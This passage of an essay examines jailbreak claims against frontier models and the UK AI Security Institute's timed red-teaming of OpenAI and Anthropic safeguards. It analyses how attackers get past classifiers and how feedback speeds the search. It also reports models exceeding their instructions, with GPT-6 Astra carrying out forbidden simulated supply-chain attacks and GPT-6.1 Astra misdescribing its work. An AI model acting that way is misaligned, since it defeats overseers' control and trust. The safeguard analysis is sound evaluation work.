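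The claims about GPT-5 are timed from its release and are better documented than the rest. SecureWorld's *GPT-5 Under the Microscope* (2025) dates both NeuralTrust's and SPLX's reports to 8 August, the day after launch, so it is easy to verify how much time passed but not how much work the attacks took.

### Whether a classifier was in the way

The Opus 4 case shows how much depends on the topic. Anthropic launched the model with stricter safeguards, including Constitutional Classifiers on both requests and answers. FAR.AI announced that it had bypassed the input classifier with one repeatable technique, after which the classifier flagged nothing it sent, and that the output classifier caused it little trouble. FAR.AI appeared to have very quickly defeated a system that Anthropic had spent months testing.

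But both FAR.AI and Pliny had asked about chemical weapons. A commenter on *Claude 4 You*, who writes as a member of Anthropic's staff, replied that the company was applying its strongest protections only to biological weapons because it thought these accounted for the vast majority of the risk. Another commenter wondered whether Anthropic had added this restriction after the attacks, but the earliest archived copies of the announcement he could find already contained it.

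A member of FAR.AI's team later acknowledged that the group had missed the restriction when it announced its result. By then, FAR.AI had also found a way past the biology classifiers and reported it to Anthropic, which fixed it. He thought this had taken about 40 person-hours, a rough recollection that falls between the 33 hours of the fastest winner in Anthropic's demonstration and the winners' average of 50. His figure also suggests that the strongest classifiers made the work several times longer. The group may have used what it learned from the first attack in the second, in which case the real difference would be larger.

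FAR.AI did jailbreak Opus 4, as claimed, but the claim was misleading as a measure of Anthropic's best classifiers. In the later attack, a skilled team jailbroke those too, in about a working week.

Anthropic said in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* that it expected people to find new jailbreaks, and that the new measures did not aim to stop narrow jailbreaks or to keep every widely available fact from users. This limited aim is reasonable if weapons projects need long, reliable guidance. It also makes Anthropic's promise harder to test, because an outsider can't contradict it by posting one alarming answer and would have to extract a large amount of dangerous material.

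Two of the firms chose a petrol bomb as the forbidden subject when they tested GPT-5. OpenAI was one of four companies that said classifiers guarded dangerous biology topics on their most powerful models, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. A petrol bomb is not a biology topic, so the firms probably tested only the model's own training. OpenAI had just replaced its older refusal training with safe-completion, a method meant to give more helpful answers without making the model less safe, so the firms' results are evidence about that method.

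SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* reports NeuralTrust's broader claim that its result exposed a flaw in systems that screen each prompt in isolation. Such systems do have that flaw, which is one reason Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers. But NeuralTrust's test shows the flaw in GPT-5 only if a filter was screening prompts about petrol bombs, and nothing indicates that one was.

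Results also depend heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message. SPLX got its worst results from GPT-5 without one. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that the model scored 13.6% for safety in that test and 57.1% with a basic safety prompt. Most people who use GPT-5 through an app never use it without a system prompt, but a business that builds its own product on the model could, which is presumably why SPLX tested it that way.

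AIM Intelligence's claims would be the most serious of all if they held up, because smallpox and anthrax are clearly among the subjects that developers say they guard. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* lists four companies, including Google DeepMind and xAI. But the essay mentions classifiers that block bad outputs, so it doesn't establish whether Gemini 3 Pro also had an input classifier.

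The evidence is clearer for Opus 4.6, where a classifier was probably screening the requests about smallpox. Anthropic had had biology safeguards in place since Opus 4. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a policy that took effect less than three weeks after Opus 4.6 launched and commits the company to classifiers for chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do.

AIM Intelligence does not say whether a classifier blocked any of its researchers' attempts. It attributes its success to a drop in the model's own refusals, which it says had fallen from about 60% to 14% for one class of legitimate research questions. That might explain why the model answered, but not how the requests and answers got past separate classifiers. Either the attack also defeated the classifiers, or the answers were too vague to trigger them, or the classifiers were not active where AIM Intelligence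 ran its test. The first possibility would be remarkable, because half an hour is less than a sixtieth of the time that the fastest winner needed in Anthropic's demonstration, although that winner had to satisfy a grader on eight questions.

### How much the attacks unlocked, and whether they work again

At least two of the attacks on GPT-5 ran over several messages. NeuralTrust needed three and Tenable four. FAR.AI's attack on Opus 4 also took several messages. AIM Intelligence did not specify in either of its claims whether it used one message or many, so it is impossible to tell whether an input classifier that reads a whole conversation would have been more likely to catch those attacks than one that reads a single message.

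The three or four messages count only the conversation that succeeded, so they don't show how much work the jailbreak took. None of these firms reports how many conversations failed first, except SPLX, which ran more than 1,000 test attacks and published scores instead of a single success. But its scores cover much more than dangerous knowledge. For example, GPT-5 scored 1.7% without a system prompt in the "business alignment" category, and a poor result there is weak evidence about weapons risk.

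The quality of the answers is equally uncertain, because jailbroken answers can read well and still contain serious errors. According to Android Authority, AIM Intelligence's team described Gemini's smallpox instructions as "viable", but the team was assessing its own jailbreak. AIM Intelligence could have had an independent biologist assess the instructions and published only the verdict, since there are good reasons not to publish the instructions themselves.

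The reports on the Gemini 3 Pro claim in Android Authority and Notebookcheck both go back to a single article in the South Korean newspaper Maeil Business Newspaper, so they do not independently confirm it. AIM Intelligence repeated the claim in its press release about Opus 4.6. EIN Presswire, which distributed the release, disclaims responsibility for its accuracy.

FAR.AI independently tested Gemini 3 Pro and several other models by asking them, without any jailbreak, to persuade people of harmful things. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI reports that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all the requests, including ones about mass murder and torture, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted the clearly harmful ones. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35% of requests on the same harmful topics. These results make it more believable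 that AIM Intelligence could get past Gemini's refusal training in five minutes, but they give no information about biology classifiers, which don't cover persuasion.

The claims about GPT-5 come closest to a reproduction. Different firms obtained similar forbidden instructions within a day of each other, so the model's training very probably had a weakness there. But each firm used its own technique, so it is unclear how reliably any one technique works.

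Developers' responses do little to settle whether these claims are true. OpenAI told SC Media that its safeguards were continually improving, and a spokesperson said that red-teamers had spent about 5,000 hours on the model, but the company neither confirmed nor disputed the particular attacks. Android Authority asked Google for comment and recorded no reply. The lack of a reply does not show that a claim is true or that the developer has fixed the problem. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article from May 2026 carried by The Spokesman-Review, describes a weakness in Claude's safeguards against hacking that remained unfixed weeks after the security firm LayerX reported it. Fixing it might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences.

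Pliny's claim about Grok 4.5 is the least documented. It cannot support any conclusion about a classifier, because the topic and the number of tries are unknown and there is no known reply from xAI. FAR.AI later tried one set of attacks on four models, and its results are better evidence of how Grok compares with its competitors.

### Why the claims come so fast

Most people who attack a new model use techniques they developed on older ones. NeuralTrust jailbroke xAI's Grok 4 two days after its release, SecurityWeek reports, and then used its own technique on GPT-5. AIM Intelligence published research on attacks in 2025, before either of its launch claims. The "24 hours" or "30 minutes" in such a claim is therefore the time it took to find that an existing technique still worked.

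Old techniques carry over particularly well when refusal training is the only obstacle. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that many universal jailbreaks that worked against most models' refusals were already public. Fewer people had techniques ready for classifiers, which were still unusual. Anthropic expected this advantage to shrink as attackers adapted, but did not know whether defenders would adapt faster.

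A launch also brings many people to the same target at once. Suppose that N people search independently, and that each of them would need H hours on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. The average wait until the first success is then

H / N hours

The demonstration produced one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 person-hours. At that rate, 1,000 people working at once would find one in less than four hours, even though the classifier would be no weaker.

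The formula breaks down for very short times because it assumes a newcomer could succeed in the first minute. In the demonstration, nobody got all eight answers in less than 33 hours. Adding people shortens the wait, but not below the time the fastest of them needs. Many people trying at once can explain a jailbreak that appears a day or two after launch, as in a 48-hour claim about Claude Fable 5. A universal jailbreak of a strong classifier in 30 minutes would almost certainly require a technique somebody already had.

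Journalists write about the first jailbreak of a famous model but have little reason to write about later ones, so a firm that wants attention has to publish within days. Firms whose attacks failed, or worked only on something trivial, publish nothing.

All of this tends to make classifiers look weaker than they are. A reader who sees "jailbroken in 30 minutes" will probably assume that the attack beat every safeguard, when it may have beaten only refusal training, on one question about a subject no classifier covers. Public demonstrations also don't test slower safeguards such as account bans, which matter little to a researcher who needs one screenshot but would disrupt someone who needs weeks of guidance. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point in The Spokesman-Review: "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." That is true of the design, but it is not evidence that the other layers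 would have caught any of these attacks.

### Jailbreaks that nobody announces

Public claims can also make classifiers look stronger than they are, because not every jailbreak is made public. The Spokesman-Review reports that some people hoard new jailbreaks so they can use them before companies close the loophole.

The speed of repairs gives attackers a strong incentive to keep their jailbreaks private. Anthropic says it can train a new classifier on a reported attack in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, although deploying it can take days. In one test, the researchers split a record of earlier attacks by date and trained a classifier on variations of the first half. The success rate of the attacks in the second half dropped from 11% to 0.53%. Publishing a jailbreak may therefore lead to a fix that also blocks many similar ones. Attacks that become public will tend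 to come from people who value attention more than continued access.

People who want to help the developer also withhold their findings, at least for a while. FAR.AI tested GPT-5 for OpenAI before launch and found its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that FAR.AI still bypassed all the real-time safeguards, and that OpenAI addressed the vulnerability before release. This result was much more important than the petrol bomb recipe that the press covered in launch week, but FAR.AI disclosed it later, in a newsletter, and did not say how many hours the bypass took.

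Private finds can be good news, since OpenAI had repaired this one before the public could use the model. They are worrying when nobody reports them. Anthropic considers it unlikely that an attacker would find an effective universal jailbreak alone, or buy one, and keep using it for long. It argues that bounty hunters and people who post jailbreaks publicly would soon find the same weakness, which Anthropic would then repair. It also pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or up to $520 an hour for someone who needs 50 hours.

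This argument is weaker for the best classifiers than for ordinary ones. If a jailbreak takes a skilled person a week to find, others will rediscover it slowly, so a private one may last a long time. Anthropic also observes that its classifiers block so few subjects that most users have little incentive to attack them. It counts this as an advantage, but fewer honest people will then find a weakness that a dishonest person is already using. Anthropic expected effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most about one day in every five to ten. It could give no such estimate for private jailbreaks, because nobody can count them.

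The lack of public jailbreaks is still some evidence that the classifiers are strong. People have posted universal jailbreaks that anyone can copy for models with only refusal training, and if equally easy ones existed for the biology topics that classifiers guard, somebody would probably have posted those too. The jailbreaks that remain unpublished therefore probably take skill or a lot of work to find.

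## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute work with developers, pose as attackers, and time how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. Launch-week claims rarely include a reliable figure for the work involved. In 2026 the researchers tested the safeguards against hacking in two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found universal jailbreaks for both, often within hours.

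### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes by using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new universal jailbreak. The Institute estimates that this took about 40 times as much effort.

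The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That description is broader than the evidence, which covers two unnamed systems and one subject. The Institute doesn't say whether the same company made both systems. It also warns that progress can look fast or slow depending on the systems and subjects measured.

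One jailbreak time per system is very little data. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour of searching, two equally strong systems would produce a gap this large, in this order, only about 2% of the time. The second system was therefore very probably harder to jailbreak, but the 95% interval for the true ratio of average jailbreak times would run from about 1 to about 1,600.

The two times also measure different kinds of work. The testers spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a technique that was already public, but spent the seven hours on research. A developer can produce a jump like this once, by blocking widely known techniques, so there is no reason to expect another 40-fold increase, to about 280 hours, from the next round of improvements.

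The difficulty of jailbreaking can vary as much between subjects as between systems. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the Institute's researchers, reports that jailbreaking took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers often build monitoring for only one subject, and a subject with few harmless uses is easier to guard. Davies also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, switch off any separate classifier and remove the refusal training with little effort, and the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

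More capable models were not reliably safer. The Institute compared models' scores on a set of hard science questions with how often attacks from a public contest succeeded against them. The scores explained less than 10% of the variation in attack success. The Institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much work developers put into them. A capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language that a weaker monitoring model doesn't.

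By December 2025 the Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. It says the forbidden information obtained with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model would give without safeguards, so the jailbreak tax was small. The 40-fold comparison measures only whether the model complied, not whether a novice could have used the answers. The Institute expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the seven-hour one.

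### GPT-5.5 and a fix that the Institute could not verify

Harmful hacking requests are harder to block than harmful biology requests because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 with two stages of monitoring in addition to the model's refusal training. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower reasoning model identifies the kind of threat, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. The system monitors both prompts and answers, so it acts as both an input and an output classifier.

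OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the Institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited content on every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied, including in multi-message conversations where the model acted as an agent (using software tools to carry out a task by itself). OpenAI doesn't say how many queries it supplied.

This is much stronger evidence than most launch-week claims, because the developer chose the forbidden queries, the jailbreak worked on all of them, and the developer published the result even though it was unflattering. Success in agent settings matters particularly for hacking, because an agent can carry out a cyberattack as well as describe one.

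OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times. But the version it gave the Institute had a configuration problem, so the Institute couldn't verify whether the final safeguards worked. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* give the same account, based on the Institute's announcement.

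OpenAI launched the model anyway. It says the final version blocked every verified serious hacking jailbreak from its other external red-teaming campaigns. But it reports those campaigns separately from the Institute's test, so this doesn't establish that the final version blocked the six-hour jailbreak.

The fix may have blocked the Institute's technique and its close variants, only the wording that the Institute reported, or neither. Replaying the jailbreak on a few of the original queries would have shown whether the fix blocked at least the reported wording, and would probably have taken much less than six hours. Showing that it also blocked variants would have required a new search. Even if the fix had held, a retest would not have shown how long the next universal jailbreak would take to find.

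OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed an internal version of the published account and concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. There were reasonable arguments for launching, on the grounds that a jailbreak would do limited harm. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.5 to be below Critical, the highest level of hacking ability in its risk framework. In the Institute's separate capability tests, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders in one of ten attempts. OpenAI could also suspend suspicious accounts. But none of this shows that the classifiers could stop a jailbreak. The only evidence for that was OpenAI's own claim, so it would have been prudent to assume the six-hour jailbreak still worked until someone outside the company had rerun it.

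OpenAI reports better results for biology on the same model. Expert red-teamers got past GPT-5.5's refusal training with sustained effort, but the reasoning monitor identified the important jailbreaks. The launch version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that OpenAI had verified. OpenAI opened a bounty to find out whether a reproducible universal jailbreak for biology existed after release. The better results fit the Institute's earlier finding that developers guard biology best, although the Institute did not run these tests.

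### GPT-5.6 Sol and 700,000 hours of automated search

OpenAI put far more effort into testing its next model family, GPT-5.6. Sol is the most capable of the three models. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and released it publicly on 9 July. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the US government had asked for a staggered release, reportedly because of security concerns like those behind the export controls on Anthropic.

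OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a new safeguard classifier that reads Sol's internal activations while the model writes. If the activations suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the answer while a second check decides whether to block it. The classifier resembles Anthropic's probe. OpenAI says Sol's hacking safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. The extra blocks will include some legitimate work, and OpenAI lets ChatGPT users send a blocked request to a less capable model.

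On a deliberately difficult set of test cases, the monitoring system had the following detection rates:

| | Reading the prompt | Reading the answer | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Hacking | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

A quarter of the dangerous hacking prompts therefore got past the check on prompts. If "overall" means that at least one of the checks detected the case, the two checks mostly missed the same hacking cases. With independent misses, the overall rate would be

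1 − (1 − 0.749) × (1 − 0.798) = 94.9%

The actual rate was 80.6%, less than one percentage point better than reading the answer alone. A second check adds little protection if it misses the same cases as the first. The test cases include borderline ones, so the rates don't predict how often the system would miss an ordinary dangerous request.

OpenAI also spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, a figure it had already given at the time of the preview. A GPU hour here means an hour on an Nvidia A100, a processor introduced in 2020, or the equivalent on other chips. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, the search would cost about $1 million, far more than the $30,000 available to the novice attacker in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

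The company measured its best attack on CyberGym, a collection of hacking tasks that can each take hundreds of interactions with software tools. With no safeguards blocking it, Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks without the jailbreak and 83.0% with it, so the jailbreak tax was less than 1%. With the safeguards on, Sol solved 10.0% using the jailbreak. After OpenAI made further changes, it solved none.

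Long tasks help the defender because the classifiers get many chances to stop them. Suppose a task takes 300 interactions and a single block ends it. If blocks were independent, the safeguards would need to block only about 0.7% of interactions to reduce the success rate from 83.0% to 10.0%. A low success rate on long tasks therefore doesn't imply that the classifiers detect most individual requests. Someone who needed only a short answer could have succeeded much more than 10% of the time.

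The final 0% applies to one attack, which OpenAI had studied and then defended against. It shows that the fix worked, but provides little evidence about attacks the search hadn't found.

### What the Institute still found

Over several rounds, the Institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI changed the system in response. They had worked in a similar way before. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint red-teaming of safeguards against biological misuse, with quick feedback so that the company could fix weaknesses.

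In every round of testing on GPT-5.6, the Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking. Some let the model carry out long tasks as an agent, including finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them. The Institute often developed these jailbreaks within hours, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its abilities on public hacking benchmarks. The Institute expects further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

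| System | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First unnamed system | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, using a public weakness |
| Second unnamed system, six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | Hacking | Often "within hours", in several rounds |

GPT-5.6 may still have been better defended than GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave testers more information about the safeguards than ever before, which would have helped them find jailbreaks faster. "Within hours" could also mean two hours or 20. OpenAI does not report how long each round took, so readers can't tell whether later jailbreaks took longer to find than earlier ones. If they did, that would be the best evidence that the repairs were making the system stronger.

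Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI says it had mitigated all of their findings before launch, but says only that by then it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks the Institute reported. It is therefore unclear whether all of those jailbreaks were fixed.

OpenAI's standard procedure is to reproduce a reported jailbreak, change the safeguards, and test the jailbreak again. The first step checks that the attack works for the developer as well as the tester, which is stronger confirmation than any of the launch-week claims had. If the retest uses only the original prompts, a narrow fix can look like a general one.

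Repairs make the next search much longer only if few weaknesses remain. Suppose a system has M weaknesses, and an expert looking for any particular one would need h hours on average. If the searches are independent, the average time to find the first is

h / M hours

With 20 weaknesses and h = 120, finding the first takes six hours on average. Repairing it increases the average time to find the next to about 6.3 hours, and repairing ten only doubles the original time, to 12 hours. A good repair may remove several weaknesses at once, as in Anthropic's experiment, where training on variations of earlier attacks blocked most later ones. The Institute's success in every round suggests that many weaknesses remained in GPT-5.6, or that OpenAI's changes introduced new ones.

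### What special access is worth

OpenAI says it aims to make universal jailbreaks take considerable time and effort to find, since some probably exist for any model. Safeguards that experts can jailbreak in hours seem to fall short of that aim. OpenAI points out that, unlike a real attacker, the Institute could read the exact policy wording and the monitor's reasoning, and could see in real time how the classifiers had labelled each exchange.

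The policy wording is probably the least valuable of these. It saves testers some trial and error by showing which requests are allowed and which are forbidden. But outsiders can learn part of this from OpenAI's public descriptions of its restrictions, and more by noticing which requests the system blocks.

Live labels help more, because they show a tester whether a failed attempt got past the classifiers and which part needs more work. Ordinary users don't see these labels. An answer that stops halfway or an offer to switch models suggests that a classifier intervened, but a polite refusal could come from the model's training. Users also can't tell how close a successful request came to being blocked.

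The monitor's reasoning is probably the most useful, since it shows why an attempt failed. A tester can then change the part of the request that caused the failure instead of guessing.

A combination lock shows how much detailed feedback can shorten a search. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, nobody needs more than 40 tries to open it. Without the clicks, someone might need all 10,000, which is 250 times as many. If outsiders attacking a classifier were slowed by the same factor, a search that took the Institute six hours would take them 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. Their disadvantage is probably smaller, because they get some feedback.

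That would be a serious obstacle for one person. If 100 equally skilled people searched independently, and the chance of success were the same in every hour, each would work for about 15 hours on average before one of them succeeded. A popular model attracts at least that many attackers, although few of them will be as skilled as the Institute's. An expert spent weeks reproducing *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which suggests that skill may matter as much as access.

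Account bans make it harder to keep trying until an attack works. OpenAI may review an account that repeatedly asks for forbidden help, apply stricter blocking to it, or suspend it. An outsider with less feedback will make more failed attempts and trigger more blocks, which makes a ban more likely. How much bans matter depends on how quickly OpenAI notices the pattern and how easily a banned user can return. OpenAI doesn't say whether the testers also risked suspension. If they didn't, their times leave out one of the main obstacles a real attacker would face.

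In Anthropic's public demonstration, outsiders jailbroke a comparable system without the kind of access that OpenAI gave the Institute. However, they faced no bans and had an automated grader to check their answers.

OpenAI's reply is therefore right about speed. The Institute's times are best read as a lower bound on how long equally skilled outsiders would need, which could easily be ten or more times longer. The reply gives much weaker support for the idea that outsiders would never succeed, because the special access helped the testers find weaknesses that already existed. OpenAI says all the testers used a connection that mirrored the behaviour of the public product, so anyone who obtained a finished jailbreak could probably have used it without seeing any classifier labels.

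Special access lets a small team find more weaknesses in safeguards before launch, so it is a sensible way to test them, but it gives a poor estimate of how long the safeguards will withstand attacks afterwards. OpenAI could measure the difference by giving one expert team full access and another only ordinary accounts, with the usual risk of suspension, and comparing how long each team takes to jailbreak the model.

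### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was the first model the company rated Critical for hacking. A jailbreak of Astra could therefore do more harm than one of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch on 3 September, reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol.

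This improvement is in refusal training, so it adds to the protection the classifiers provide. If the same share of attacks still gets past the classifiers, and the two defences fail independently, about a fifth as many attacks would succeed against the whole system. But the 91.5% figure doesn't measure how long an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak, so it can't be compared with the Institute's six hours for GPT-5.5.

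Part of the gap between the two models may come from how OpenAI builds such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of prompts on biology, violence and hacking, which other AI models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. Sol would naturally do badly on prompts that attackers developed against it or its predecessors. The fairest test of Astra would use prompts developed against it.

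OpenAI took some precautions against overstating the result. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that it had not used to produce Astra's training data, so Astra could not score well on those just by having trained on that attacker's prompts. OpenAI also ran conversations in which the attacker could adapt its approach to Astra's answers. A model passes that test only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all of the attacker's attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the model would withstand ten attempts only about 41% of the time. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models in these conversations too. Neither test included the production classifiers.

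OpenAI also says it retests jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure its safeguards still block them. If these include the Institute's six-hour jailbreak, OpenAI has now checked the fix that the Institute couldn't verify in April, though this wouldn't be an independent check.

Two other changes make a long search harder. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, Astra refuses a wider range of hacking requests, and the monitoring looks at more context. An attacker whose failed attempts raise suspicion may therefore face a stricter model than an ordinary user. OpenAI also limited the most advanced hacking help to a small group of testers at first, but that limit seems to depend largely on the same kinds of refusals and classifiers. If so, a universal jailbreak might get around it.

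### Tests with the safeguards off

The most widely reported British results on OpenAI's later models measure how the models behave on their own, not how well their safeguards work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a simulation in which the Institute switched off Astra's hacking classifiers and, without jailbreaking the model, tested whether it stayed within its instructions. Astra carried out a forbidden attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The Institute notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour.

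OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in OpenAI's tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits or describe its own work accurately. These are also problems with the model's behaviour, and they don't show how well classifiers would have resisted attacks.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Institute's hardest simulated company network in 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That was the fastest of its 12 attempts, all of which succeeded. The Institute tested a version without the public model's guardrails against hacking, so this time measures how quickly the model could attack a network. It is especially easy to confuse with the six hours for GPT-5.5, which is how long people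 needed to get past that model's safeguards.

The capability result affects how much protection six hours would provide. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, on an easier test than the new one, which Sol failed on every attempt. A jailbreak that took the same six hours to find would give an attacker access to far more capability in GPT-6.2 Astra than in either of those models, so Astra needs stronger safeguards to keep the risk constant.

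OpenAI told reporters that the Institute had tested a pre-release version. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, the company said that the released model has stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking help and that users need extra vetting for wider access. Both measures should reduce misuse, but the statement includes no figure for how long an expert would need to get past them.

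## Claude Fable 5, from launch to suspension and return

The UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 early enough for OpenAI to change the safeguards before launch. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the most important report came after launch and led to the model's suspension. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on it, and Anthropic suspended it for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

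Two separate jailbreak claims preceded the suspension. Pliny the Liberator announced one within 48 hours of launch. Researchers at Amazon described the other in a report that reached the White House. Press accounts often merged them. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, for example, attributes the government's alarm to reports from both Amazon and another researcher. The fullest account of the decision, Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), mentions only Amazon's report.

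### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 has no classifiers against hacking, so Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. Fable 5 was open to the public, so its safeguards had to block access to the model's full hacking ability. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

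The hacking safeguards follow the design of Constitutional Classifiers++, with a probe in front of a separate classifier. When the system blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told about the switch. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, and work on rival frontier models. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

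An attacker who got past the classifiers would gain an advantage over using Opus 4.8 mostly in building exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests without safeguards, Mythos 5 built a full working exploit for the Firefox browser in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. The two models were much closer at reproducing a known flaw from a description, scoring 83.8% and 78.1%.

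Anthropic also ran Fable 5's classifiers on a benchmark for building exploits against Chrome's JavaScript engine. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a budget of 300. But as with GPT-5.6 Sol, a good result on long tasks is weak evidence of how well the classifiers handle single questions.

### What red-teamers found before launch

Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but did not expect them to be perfect. Most of the red-teamers attempted the same set of tasks, such as writing ransomware or compromising a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability.

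| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | A jailbreak for single questions, later extended to some steps of longer tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours, 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier attack, about five more on another method | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
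| 10a Labs | Probably Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed |

Anthropic said in its launch post that a bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but nearly all of that work was on Opus 4.8. The result is still relevant to Fable 5 because Opus 4.8's safeguards used the same classifier and a probe trained on the same data, though Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems were not identical.

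The bounty on Fable 5 itself was much smaller than the public bounty. At the public bounty's submission rate, its 2,000 attempts represent about 20 hours of work. Two attempts in 100,000 succeeded in the public bounty, and at that success rate the expected number of jailbreaks in 2,000 attempts would be 0.04. Finding none would therefore be almost certain, even if Fable 5's safeguards were several times weaker. Real attackers could also automate their attacks through Anthropic's API and rewind a conversation after a block, which participants in these bounties couldn't do.

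Quartz (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and others did thousands of hours of red-teaming. The efforts timed in the system card total little more than 1,000 hours. Anthropic's figure may well be right, but it must include a lot of testing that the card doesn't itemise.

The unnamed partner tried thirty public jailbreaks on Fable 5 in single messages, and all of them failed. But within a few hours, UK AISI's experts developed a new jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had evidently blocked known techniques well, but this gave less protection against people who could invent their own. UK AISI could not reliably get the model to complete long tasks, and its work was still under way when Anthropic launched the model. It warned against comparing its times with those for other models,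 because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The few hours it needed therefore don't show that Fable 5 was easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.5, which took six hours.

### Pliny's claim

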